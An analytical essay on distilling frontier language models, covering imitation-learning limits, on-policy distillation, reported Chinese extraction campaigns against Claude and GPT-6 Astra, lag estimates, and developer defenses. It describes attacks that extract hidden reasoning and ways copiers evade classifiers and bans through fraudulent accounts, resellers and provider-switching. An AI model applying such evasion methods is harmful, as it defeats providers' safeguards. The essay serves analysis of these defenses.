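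Larger students also need fewer examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares the R1 students with Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on s1K, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen problems with reasoning traces. At 32 billion parameters, the s1K model scored 87.0% on MATH and 60.1% on GPQA, close to the R1 student's 91.4% and 59.6%, but only 36.7% on AIME, against the R1 student's 83.3%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the s1K model was far behind the R1 student on all three tests. Perhaps a large model already has most of the knowledge that the easier problems require, and a few traces are enough to teach it to use that knowledge. The hardest problems seem to require many more examples, whatever the student's size.

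Size therefore mainly limits people who want a cheap copy. It matters much less for a developer such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 is far larger than any of these student models.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) fits a formula that predicts a student's performance from its size, the number of tokens it trains on, and how well the teacher predicts text. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary pretraining for the same computation, up to a level of computation that rises with the student's size. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student does better to train the student directly. A follower that distills a competitor's model is in the first situation, because the leader has already trained the teacher.

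*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses the same experiments, notes that the strongest teacher is not always the best one. For a student of fixed size trained on a fixed number of tokens, improving the teacher helps up to a point and then makes the student worse. The best teacher depends on the student's training budget as well as its size. Busbridge and colleagues studied pretraining on ordinary web text, which is very different from buying reasoning traces from a closed service, so their formula is a poor guide to a follower's exact savings.

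### Why copying falls short

Even a large student with plenty of data may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, a problem Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analyzed in 2011 in work on teaching machines by example. Suppose a developer trains a self-driving system only on recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show how to get back from the edge. When the system eventually drifts to the edge, it hasn't learned how to return and may drift further.

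The effect grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in a situation that the teacher has shown it. In the worst case, after its first mistake it is lost and gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 of a T-step task costs T steps, at step 2 it costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

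$$\varepsilon\,\big(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\big)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, this comes to 0.055 wrong steps in a 10-step task and about 5 in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long has about ninety times as many errors. A student that recovered from each mistake immediately would get only 0.1 steps wrong in 100.

Language models have the same problem whenever early choices affect later ones. After a student writes a wrong line in a proof or makes a bad change to a program, it is in a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover, because the teacher would not have made that mistake. Reasoning traces help somewhat because they show the teacher making and correcting mistakes, but these are the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's. The problem should be worst in long agent tasks, because they can involve hundreds of actions.

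Ross and his co-authors proposed letting the student act, asking the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, adding the answers to the training data and repeating. Under suitable conditions the number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student writes the text, and the teacher gives a probability for each token that the student chose. Training minimizes

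$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{q_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right]$$

The text now comes from the student (x ∼ q_θ), and the student's probability is in the numerator. The loss is high wherever the student writes something to which the teacher assigns low probability, so the student gets corrections in the situations it reaches.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this method with reinforcement learning (RL). RL typically gives the student one score at the end of an attempt, which doesn't show which steps were good, whereas the teacher's probabilities give it feedback on every token. In Lu's comparison, on-policy distillation brought the student to the teacher's level in seven to ten times fewer training steps than RL needed.

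A follower usually cannot do this with a closed model, because it would need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Developers can use the method with their own models or with open-weight ones. The nearest substitute with a closed model is asking it to judge the student's attempt, which takes a query each time and gives much less information than a probability for every token.

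### Practice after copying

Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks avoids the problem without any teacher. The student works from its own mistakes and earns a reward only if it recovers from them. But a student that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Distillation can make the student good enough that some of its attempts succeed.

The R1 students show how well distillation and RL can work together. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected results from teams that trained these students further with RL. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student improved from 72.6% to 79.7%, nearly matching R1's 79.8%. The 7-billion-parameter student improved from 55.5% to 69.8%. The smallest improved from 28.9% to 43.1% with one team but only to 33.3% with another, so the result depends a good deal on how the team does the RL.

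In the same table, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored much lower, at 47.0%, when DeepSeek trained it with RL alone. That comparison strongly favors distillation, but it may not hold everywhere. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* reports that studies disagree about whether distillation or RL improves a model's reasoning more, which makes it hard to tell where the value of a leading model's traces comes from. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* combined a teacher's guidance and RL in one procedure and found that it substantially outperformed both standard RL and on-policy distillation, on first attempts and when the student had several tries at each problem.

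DeepSeek trained R1 itself in a similar order. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied RL, fine-tuned the model again on selected outputs, and ran a second round of RL. A follower with access to a good teacher can replace some of this work, particularly the early examples, but it still needs tasks with reliable checks and the compute to train on them. Epoch AI similarly argues that reasoning across many kinds of environment usually takes large-scale RL as well as distillation.

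### What exact reasoning traces add

The quality of the copied data matters less if student models can practice afterwards. This affects the value of hiding reasoning traces, a defense that closed developers rely on heavily. OpenAI, for example, reports cutting the success rate of one kind of extraction attack from 54% to 0.2%.

In November 2026 OpenAI published an internal study of how much a teacher's exact reasoning traces add when a student learns cyber skills. Every run trained the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. In the baseline, the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries, and tool interactions that a user would normally see. In the other version, the student had access to the exact reasoning traces.

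After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on visible outputs. That changed after additional RL, which O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes as lightweight. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student trained on exact traces was then ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is inference computation, meaning what the model uses while it works on a task.

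One possible explanation is that the exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has room to do so. Summaries might teach shorter reasoning that is more efficient on a tight budget. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit how much cyber skill a copier gains. The result supports this for a copier willing to spend heavily on each task, as a serious attacker might well be. It gives weaker support to the general claim that hiding traces holds followers back, because after some RL the visible outputs were often the better training data. OpenAI also has a reason to stress the benefit, since it sells the models it is protecting.

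The independent paper *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) points further in the same direction. It found that after RL, students trained on the data that current services provide had improved as much at reasoning as students trained on full hidden traces. This result concerns reasoning in general and OpenAI's concerns cyber skills, so the two do not directly conflict, but they suggest different answers about how much a copier loses when it cannot see the traces.

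### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Training a student only to imitate its teacher doesn't push it to surpass the teacher, because every objective above reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. To do better, the student needs information that the teacher's ordinary output doesn't contain.

The simplest way to get training data that is better than a teacher's typical output is to check its answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem one time in five. If a developer asks it ten times, there is an 89% chance that at least one answer is right. If an automatic check can find that answer, the developer can train on it and discard the rest. The student then trains on correct solutions to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. Griot and colleagues filtered their students' training data in this way, keeping only correct traces. Filtering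 cannot help with problems that the teacher never solves.

Reinforcement learning uses the check more directly, because the student can find solutions the teacher never wrote. The R1 student that matched its teacher on the AIME is the clearest example here, but that result comes from one contest of 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On GPQA the same student started more than 9 points behind R1, and RL on mathematics problems is unlikely to teach it much science.

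Giving the teacher the solution has a similar effect. In on-policy self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher copy also sees a reference solution and gives feedback on each token of the student's attempt. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes results on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in which the student improved on its starting model and matched or beat a standard RL method with far fewer training tokens. Because the teacher and student were the same model, a more capable teacher can't explain the improvement. The reference solution is the obvious explanation, but the paper cautions that the usual comparisons do not separate its effect from other changes in how the teacher behaves when it has extra text to read.

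A follower can also improve the student by pretraining a larger base model or by combining data from several teachers that are strong in different areas. Either could produce a student that is better overall than any one of its teachers, but both require the follower to use its own computation, as does RL at scale. The leader can use the same methods to improve on its own released model, usually with more computation and without waiting for the release.

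## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation?

Three American security agencies call distillation the core of how Chinese developers build their models. Engineers who train open-weight models describe it as one useful input among many. Published estimates fall between these views and suggest that without distillation the best Chinese models would trail by about a year instead of about six months. Nobody has measured the effect directly, and some of the gains attributed to distillation may have come from rented chips or the followers' own research.

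### The reported campaigns

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which counts exchanges (a request to Claude and its reply). In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 13 million of 16 million suspicious exchanges to MiniMax, which targeted coding and tool use. Moonshot AI's 3.4 million covered those skills as well as data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek used only about 150,000, to collect reasoning, grade answers for RL, and get replies acceptable to Chinese censors on politically sensitive questions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

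In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign (Ofonagoro 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, the alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives larger counts. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of this table converts them to daily averages.

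| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu in China) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
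| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | | |

These counts miss some of the copying. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them and kept the replies for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days.

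The counts also include exchanges that never became training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help develop its RL environments and work on model architecture, which is closer to research assistance than to distillation.

The volume of copying does not correspond to the quality of the models. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges with Anthropic's models as Moonshot over the same three months, but Moonshot released the strongest Chinese models of the year, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The comparison is rough because Anthropic sees only traffic to its own models, and Moonshot may have copied more from other companies. On September 30, OpenAI reported that more than 15,000 users were involved in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

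In October the news site The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash 1017. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published the server logs, account records or training data that would confirm this. Neither company had commented on the report, but Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

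### The claim that distillation is central

In February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese developers' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation "the critical core" of development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. Their scale is good evidence that the companies find distillation worth paying for, but it does not show how much worse their models would be without it.

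The agencies' list of teachers also has a problem with dates. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but then these entries aren't evidence of how DeepSeek made the original R1, which convinced many people that China had caught up.

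They also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. Anthropic released it 37 days before K3. MiniMax redirected its collection within a day, so Moonshot could have added some Fable data late in K3's training. But Anthropic's September report describes campaigns aimed at its Opus models and only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up. The agencies may have unpublished evidence.

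Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review, carried by The Straits Times in November, found that distillation had spread from research groups into ordinary industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data. In one project, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model on them. This is strong evidence that distillation is common, but most of it concerns making small, cheap models rather than the flagship models that compete with Claude.

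An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The timing fits the official's view poorly. SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The agencies date the large campaigns from late 2024, so the gap roughly tripled during their first full year. SCSP read its values off a chart by eye and cautions that "convergence does not establish causation." The gap might also have grown even more without the copying.

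Everyone who has given a view on this has a stake in it. Anthropic sells the models it accuses others of copying, and it has used the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic names distillation and loopholes in those controls as the two things that have kept Chinese developers close. The American agencies work for a government that treats AI as a contest with China.

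None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, also report that Alibaba had not replied to their questions. Lambert is more independent, but he too builds open models with data from stronger ones.

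### What the copied data could contribute

Lambert's Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates the size of the February haul. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable, so the haul was large enough to improve a model's post-training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, and he did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese models' abilities.

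The September counts weaken the part of his argument that rests on volume. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported for it in February. If the exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, Alibaba's 151 million would total 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than anyone is known to use for fine-tuning. Alibaba must have discarded most of these tokens or used them for something else. Past some point, more exchanges probably add very little, which would also help explain why Alibaba did not overtake Moonshot.

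Lambert also argues that RL now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to. The follower has to do this training itself, and generating the attempts takes most of the computation. He therefore expects distillation to matter less as RL grows. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a field where it is weak, such as research-level physics, and needs examples to start from. He adds that teams building open models, including Olmo 3, have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers.

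A researcher at the AI company Zyphra makes a similar case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) and predicts that cutting Chinese developers off would not hamper them much. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, by RL alone, starting from a base model with no copied reasoning. The process was less efficient and the model had some odd habits, but it worked. A developer without a teacher model can also have its own model try each problem many times, then fine-tune it on the correct attempts. If Chinese companies needed more expert examples, they could pay Chinese experts to write them, as American companies pay doctors, lawyers and scientists through data firms such as Scale and Mercor. Zyphra distills from other companies' models because that is cheaper than paying people.

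The growth of RL can also support the other side. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. If a student can learn from text what its teacher learned through compute-intensive trial and error, then each answer it copies saves more compute than it used to.

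The value of distillation therefore depends on how much of a teacher's RL a student can absorb before it needs RL of its own. The R1 students absorbed most of it in contest mathematics, but a student would probably absorb less in long agent tasks, where mistakes accumulate. The Zyphra researcher points out that the hard parts of RL are building varied environments and checking answers reliably, and a teacher's solutions do not help much with either. But followers also use teachers for this work. Z.ai had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the software environments that Xiaomi's customers worked in.

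### Other reasons followers keep up

China has many of the world's best AI researchers. More than half of the leading ones, measured by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, though many work in the United States. Chinese developers have also made real technical advances, particularly in doing more with fewer chips. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that efficiency is much more central to research in China than in the United States, largely out of necessity. He cited Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores its parameters as low-precision numbers so that it runs on less hardware, and listed distillation as another way to cope with the chip shortage.

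Chinese developers also learn from each other. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a view heard in China that DeepSeek publishes a near-frontier base model and other companies make up the remaining gap through post-training. If so, much of the apparent copying from America is copying from DeepSeek.

Chinese companies also rely on American chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards that fall just below the limits in the export rules. Smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of better chips. But the largest source is chips rented in data centers abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers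 flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

Rented chips are hard to count, which complicates every estimate of what distillation adds. Outsiders who underestimate a Chinese developer's computing power are likely to attribute too much of its success to distillation.

### Epoch AI's three routes

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power, or compute, could keep up with them. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch considered three ways to get more out of limited compute: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each one narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more. If both developers become twice as efficient,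 the gap is still tenfold.

Followers don't seem to have an advantage in inventing new methods. DeepSeek has produced some well-known techniques, including a way to cut the memory a model needs while running and an RL method that many others have adopted. A shortage of chips may also push researchers to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the leaders, who have more of it, can test more ideas, and some methods help larger models more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch thinks the leaders are more likely to find new methods quickly.

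Followers clearly do replicate leaders' work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch estimates that training one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. But a follower that understood a new method on the day the leader released it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply look up what works. Leaders can also learn from followers, whose papers they read.

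Training on a stronger model's outputs helps followers much more than leaders, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch found that after training on R1's answers, Alibaba's Qwen models matched models pretrained with several times more compute on GPQA, and models pretrained with hundreds of times more on MATH. Epoch also gives two examples that don't rely on a single test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth of the tokens, though its training included other improvements besides distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, but human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

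Epoch weakly guesses from this that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. It concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot fully keep up, though it does not rule out that they could. Epoch admits that its evidence is indirect. One example measures tokens and another measures parameters, and neither converts directly into compute. The examples also come mostly from models well below the frontier, so the saving for a model as large as Kimi K3 could be quite different.

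### From compute to months

A saving in compute can be turned into a lag. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's effective compute (its chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them) grows by a factor g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after a lag, in months, of

$$L = 12\,\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, twice the 6.5 months it observes. It attributes the difference to distillation, citing an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and has the same effect as having four times as many chips. These numbers fit the formula. With R = 16, a lag of 13 months implies that effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year, and cutting R from 16 to 4 at that rate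 gives a lag of 6.5 months.

But the 13 months is a prediction from the compute gap, and distillation is only one possible reason the lag is 6.5 months instead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which builds on the Institute for Progress's work, gives nearly the same figures: China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. It attributes the difference to "drafting", a cycling term for riding in another rider's slipstream. Drafting includes distillation, but also efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, RL environments bought cheaply after their first use, leaks, espionage and ideas picked up in conversation. If ChinaTalk is right about the total, distillation alone accounts for less than six months.

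Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The three estimates agree on a doubling, but this is not strong confirmation because at least two of them share a source.

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly followers' efficiency improves. It combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores from Artificial Analysis. For each score, it finds the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fits a line through them to see how fast the required compute fell. The weighted average was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly sixtyfold, and MIRI gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold. The more familiar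 estimate of about threefold a year comes from pretraining and leaves out post-training and distillation.

At these rates, a tenfold compute gap is much easier to close. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would need about 25 months to catch up at threefold a year, 10 months at sixteenfold and 7 months at sixtyfold. Extra chips would shorten all three times. Only MIRI's rates are compatible with the lags of four to seven months that most broad tests show.

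MIRI's figure, however, is a total that includes better algorithms and better data as well as distillation, while Epoch's is a guess at the part from distillation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's post thought MIRI's figure was an overestimate. One objection was that a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, make later models look more efficient than they are. MIRI's author replied that the decline was also steep, between roughly 16-fold and 26-fold a year, at scores where those models do not appear. Another objection was that developers tune their models to the benchmarks, which lowers the compute needed to reach a score without making the model equally capable. The two estimates are compatible because a one-time saving of several-fold from distillation could be part of an improvement that followers make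 every year, but neither figure shows how large a part.

### What happened after access tightened

The best test would be to train the same large model twice, once with a competitor's outputs and once without. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation gave a model significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it has published no figures. The next best test is to see what happens when followers lose access to the models they distill from.

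In the autumn of 2026, American companies began restricting distillation by closing one route to their models' reasoning and stepping up detection. Anthropic reported that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data from Claude. If distillation closes half the gap, the followers' lag should grow by several months as they release models trained after the change. Tom's Hardware projected in November that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine.

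The effect of the change is hard to judge so far. The United States restricted chip rentals to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to chips. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index that autumn, and the American companies released stronger models. According to The Information's unverified report, Moonshot and DeepSeek responded to Anthropic's defenses by turning to OpenAI. If so, K3.1 Pro's developer switched to distilling from a different company's models rather than going without distillation. Raschka's estimate in early December put K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. A training run takes about three months, so models trained entirely under the new restrictions would mostly appear in 2027.

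Comparing developers could separate the effects of chips and distillation, because the restrictions affect each developer differently. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, since large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. DeepSeek depends less on rented American chips because it is moving to Huawei's, but it is reportedly struggling with the new defenses. If DeepSeek slipped as much as Z.ai, that would suggest that limits on distillation were the cause, although the move to new hardware could also slow it.

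ByteDance may offer the cleanest comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models, reportedly to avoid trouble with the White House. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that gives another motive, Zhang's argument that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leaders. If ByteDance's next models keep pace with Moonshot's, distillation matters less than the American agencies believe. But ByteDance is much richer than Moonshot and rents a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, so keeping pace would be weaker evidence about the importance of distillation than falling behind would.

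## Can a developer sell access and still prevent copying?

A developer that sells access to a model can make copying slower and more expensive, but probably cannot prevent it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported steep falls in how much of their models' hidden reasoning outsiders could extract. Their defenses do much less to protect the answers, which customers pay to see, and a copier that one company blocks can try another company's model.

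### What each defense takes away

A developer can hide or summarize reasoning traces so that copiers don't get the record of how the model reached its answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic aims most of its technical defenses at protecting these traces because distillers value them more than the final text. Outsiders have still recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models, and OpenAI has confirmed some of the weaknesses that independent researchers reported.

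Companies have therefore put much of their recent work into keeping their models' reasoning hidden. Anthropic now controls how reasoning data moves between accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two other Anthropic measures, a limit on users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation and a stricter separation between models.

A developer could instead show the reasoning in an altered form that teaches a student model less. But changes large enough to hinder the student tend to make the text harder for customers to follow or the answers worse. A watermark reduces quality less. It is a statistical pattern in the model's text that can reappear in the output of a student trained on that text. It only helps to prove copying after the fact, and false alarms make it easier for an accused company to deny the charge.

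Classifiers, which are programs that sort traffic into ordinary and suspicious, limit how much a copier can collect. Some check incoming requests for signs of extraction, and others check replies for reasoning that should have stayed hidden. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. In such systems, a fast first check usually sends only doubtful cases to a slower, more careful one.

Developers use identity checks and bans to take away accounts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO. Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent abusers and bills them for the queries it blocks, so that failed attempts cost money too.

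Finding the accounts is difficult because each one sends so few requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* traces the Moonshot-linked campaign back to the first week of July 2026. The Tribune reports that volume was low at first and then rose sharply, with 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. That is an average of at most four requests per user over two days, which would not look odd in any single account. OpenAI had to find a pattern the accounts shared, and by July 28 it had shut down the whole cluster.

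Regional limits stop some copiers from buying access directly. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's output has to use fraudulent accounts or a reseller, which costs more and risks a ban.

Companies also share what they learn about copiers. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI gives other providers its indicators of compromise, the technical traces that identify an attacker. This should make it harder for a network that OpenAI has banned to start again elsewhere. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes a wider effort of this kind among large American developers.

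### How well the defenses work

All the published results come from the companies that built the defenses, and the two main ones measure different things.

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence from its own traffic that the data distillers harvested had fallen by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* makes clear that this figure counts only reasoning tokens, not final answers. Anthropic said its defenses wrongly flag less than 0.1% of innocent traffic and are about as robust as its safeguards against helping to build bioweapons.

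This measurement has the advantage of describing real copiers. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the defenses would look better than they are if a distiller used an undetected method.

OpenAI ran a controlled test in which six attacker models tried to recover protected reasoning, adapting their attacks to the system's responses. They recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

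If each attack were an independent attempt with probability p of success, a copier would need 1/p attempts on average for each success, or about 2 at 54.0% and 500 at 0.2%. For the current request, it would need about 4 at the old rate and 111 at the new one. These figures are rough, since an adaptive attack may already include many tries. The extra attempts also give the company more chances to notice and ban the account.

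OpenAI knew exactly when an attack had succeeded, which Anthropic could not know for its live traffic. But OpenAI's result covers only the methods its six attackers found. Independent researchers, or a well-funded company with months to work on it, might find others.

Even if both results are accurate, cutting the data by 99% may not cut what a student learns by 99%. Using Lambert's estimate of the length of an exchange, 1% of what Alibaba allegedly collected would still be 15 billion to 38 billion tokens, about as many as Olmo 3's developers used for all their supervised fine-tuning. The same cut would leave Z.ai, whose reported campaign was much smaller, with less than a billion tokens, well below the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks it takes to distill DeepSeek's R1. The calculation is crude because these totals include more than reasoning, but it suggests that the defenses hurt small campaigns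 far more than very large ones.

### Why protection stays partial

A developer that sells a working program has to deliver it to every customer, including a copier posing as one. Kopiczko and colleagues showed how much a small student model can learn from visible actions and reasoning summaries alone. A developer could make its answers less useful for training by making them vaguer or less complete, but that would also make the product worse.

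Resellers get around both regional limits and bans. Anthropic found one proxy service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. It notes that these networks spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban stops them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

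Distillation from purchased conversations is even harder to stop. When a data vendor sells transcripts of real people's work with Claude, the original requests were genuine, so a classifier that looks for extraction attempts has none to detect. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that this trade is still hard to catch.

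Copiers can also move to whichever provider protects its models least. An unconfirmed report in The Information said Moonshot and DeepSeek turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defenses. That is consistent with OpenAI's test, in which Astra's original safeguards failed more than half the time. OpenAI launched its better-protected models on November 17, five weeks after Anthropic announced its results. It says it is extending some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, but if the older model stays on sale with weaker protection, a copier can keep using it.

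One company's defenses have a limited effect, because a copier that loses access to the best model can switch to the best one it can still query. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI and only Anthropic's defenses worked, the copier could still learn from a model about two months behind Anthropic's. Anthropic says that addressing the problem requires cooperation among model developers and cloud platforms. But distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A smaller provider may be less willing to do that.

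None of these measures applies to an open-weight model. Once one company has distilled a closed model and published the result, everyone else can train on the copy's outputs without an account with the original developer. The leaders therefore have to stop even the most capable copier that publishes its models.

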